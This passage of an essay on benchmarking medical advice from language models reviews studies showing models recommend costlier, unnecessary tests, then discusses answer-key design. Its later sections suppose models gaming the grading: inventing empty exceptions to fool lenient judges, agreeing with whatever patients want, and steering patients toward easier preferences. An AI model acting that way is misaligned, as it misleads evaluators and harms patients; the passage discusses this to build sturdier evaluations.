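In *Comparative cost of care recommended by large language models versus treating physicians* (2026), Aran and colleagues estimated the cost of the extra tests and referrals that language models tend to recommend. According to TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans*, they had 20 general-purpose models write care plans from 200 anonymised notes on clinic and emergency visits. Other language models then listed the orders in those plans and in the physicians' own, and priced them at the 2026 rates of Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people.

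The models' plans cost an average of $314 per visit, compared with $97 for the physicians'. The cheapest model averaged $209 and the most expensive $599. Tests accounted for $105 of the $217 difference, and referrals probably made up most of the rest. In the 133 of 200 visits where physicians had ordered no tests, the models added them 45 to 79 per cent of the time, often routine blood counts, cholesterol tests and thyroid tests. Instructing the models to save money lowered the cost but did not remove the gap.

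Some of the extra care was worthwhile. TechTarget reports that nearly a fifth of the AI plans matched guidelines and included something the physician had left out. The study calculated costs from recommendations rather than actual bills, and nobody followed the patients to see whether the extra tests would have helped them. The models also had only the notes, and a doctor who has examined the patient may have good reasons for not ordering a test. But if an answer key penalises only omissions, a $314 plan could easily score higher than a $97 plan.

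The Kenyan trial suggests that a clinician can filter out much of this excess. Spending on most types of medicine was similar in both groups, and spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient with the tool. The tool cost about 4 cents per patient to run. The two studies are only loosely comparable, because the Kenyan figures cover medicines and the American study's main costs were tests and referrals.

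Models also recommend less unnecessary care when the question is narrower. An Israeli team tested six models on 15 recommendations from Choosing Wisely, a campaign against care that does patients little good. For each recommendation, the team wrote ten cases where the patient didn't need the test or treatment and five where the patient did. UA.News' *Israeli study finds AI advised unnecessary ultrasounds in 42.8% of responses* reports that the models recommended unnecessary care in 5.4 per cent of responses and wrongly advised against necessary care in 0.6 per cent.

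If each topic had the same number of responses, nearly nine-tenths of the unnecessary recommendations must have been for one of two tests, an electrocardiogram for low-risk patients or an ultrasound scan of small thyroid nodules. American specialist societies disagree about when to scan such nodules, so whether recommending a scan was a mistake depends partly on whose guideline the answer key follows. The low overall rate is consistent with Aran's result, because a model that correctly advises against a back scan when asked about one may still add five blood tests when it has to write a whole plan.

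### Building exceptions into an answer key

The simplest exception is a fact about the patient that means a criterion no longer applies. For the 79-year-old woman, the arthritis criterion might recommend an anti-inflammatory tablet unless the patient has kidney disease, has had a stomach ulcer, or takes certain blood pressure drugs. Whoever writes the key would list these facts in advance, and the judge would only have to check whether the case mentions one.

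Often the fact should reverse the criterion, not just remove it. If the woman has severe kidney disease, a reply that recommends naproxen should lose points. QOF exclusions were weak in this respect, because once a doctor had excluded a patient from an indicator, that patient's care no longer affected the score. A benchmark that only dropped criteria for patients with several illnesses would likewise test models least on the patients who are hardest to treat.

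Evaluators could also abuse such rules. A developer who sees that its model often omits a drug could add "frailty" to the exceptions, and that vague term might excuse half of the missed recommendations for older patients. Fixing the list before testing any model would prevent this. Publishing each model's score with and without exceptions would also show how much the exceptions raised it, just as published exclusion rates exposed the 91 English practices.

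A model could also exploit the rule by learning that words such as "kidney disease" in a case usually mean "don't prescribe", and it would then withhold safe and useful drugs from people with mild disease. The Choosing Wisely cases suggest that an evaluator could address this by writing pairs of cases that differ in one fact, such as whether the patient has severe kidney disease or normal kidneys. The model would get the point only if it answered both correctly, so one that always prescribed or always refused would score zero.

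Fixed lists can't cover every good reason, so a key could also give credit when the reply explains why it departs from the guideline. This worked well for doctors in the Chicago practice, but they knew that colleagues would review their reasons. If no one checks the reasons, a model could write "given your other conditions, I would not recommend this" in every answer. Fan and Yoon found judges that give credit for content a reply doesn't contain, and such judges would probably accept some of these empty reasons.

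Inventing such exceptions would raise a model's score most on questions it is least likely to answer correctly. Suppose a reply scores one point for the recommended drug or a valid exception, and the judge wrongly accepts 30 per cent of invented exceptions. A model that can reliably name the drug scores best by doing so. A model with only a one in five chance of guessing the drug averages 0.2 points by guessing and 0.3 by inventing an exception. If the key deducts a point for each exception the judge rejects, inventing one averages −0.4 points (0.3 − 0.7), so guessing scores higher.

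The judge's task is also easier if a reason must have specific parts, such as a fact from the case, the harm or lost benefit that follows from it, and what the patient should do instead. "Your kidney test is low and naproxen could lower it further, so try an anti-inflammatory gel on the knee first" has all three. Clinicians should still review a random sample of the accepted reasons, because a model can combine a real fact with a harm that doesn't follow from it.

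Preferences need different rules because they can change the right answer even when the medical facts stay the same. If the woman says she would rather risk a stroke than feel dizzy every day, a reply that adds a third blood pressure drug ignores her preference. When a recommendation is conditional, her preference can decide the right answer. When it is strong, the reply should first explain what she would give up, and then accept her decision. A reply should not earn points for offering a treatment that is dangerous for her, even if she prefers it.

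A model might exploit this rule by agreeing with whatever the patient wants. A patient with ordinary back pain may state a preference for an MRI scan and insist on it, but agreeing exposes him to false alarms and needless treatment. In *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests*, the Israeli team told The Jewish Chronicle that further work would have to establish whether models keep their judgement when patients insist on more tests.

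In a longer conversation, a model could also steer the patient towards the preference that makes its task easier. "You probably don't want yet another tablet, do you?" invites her to refuse, and if she does, the model no longer has to identify which tablet she needs. To detect this, an evaluator could write down a simulated patient's preferences before the conversation and check whether the model identifies them without changing them. The evaluator could run the same case three times, with a patient who wants fewer tablets, one who will accept any side effect to avoid a stroke, and one who demands a drug that would harm her. The advice should differ between the first two, and the third should get a clear refusal and the reason for it.
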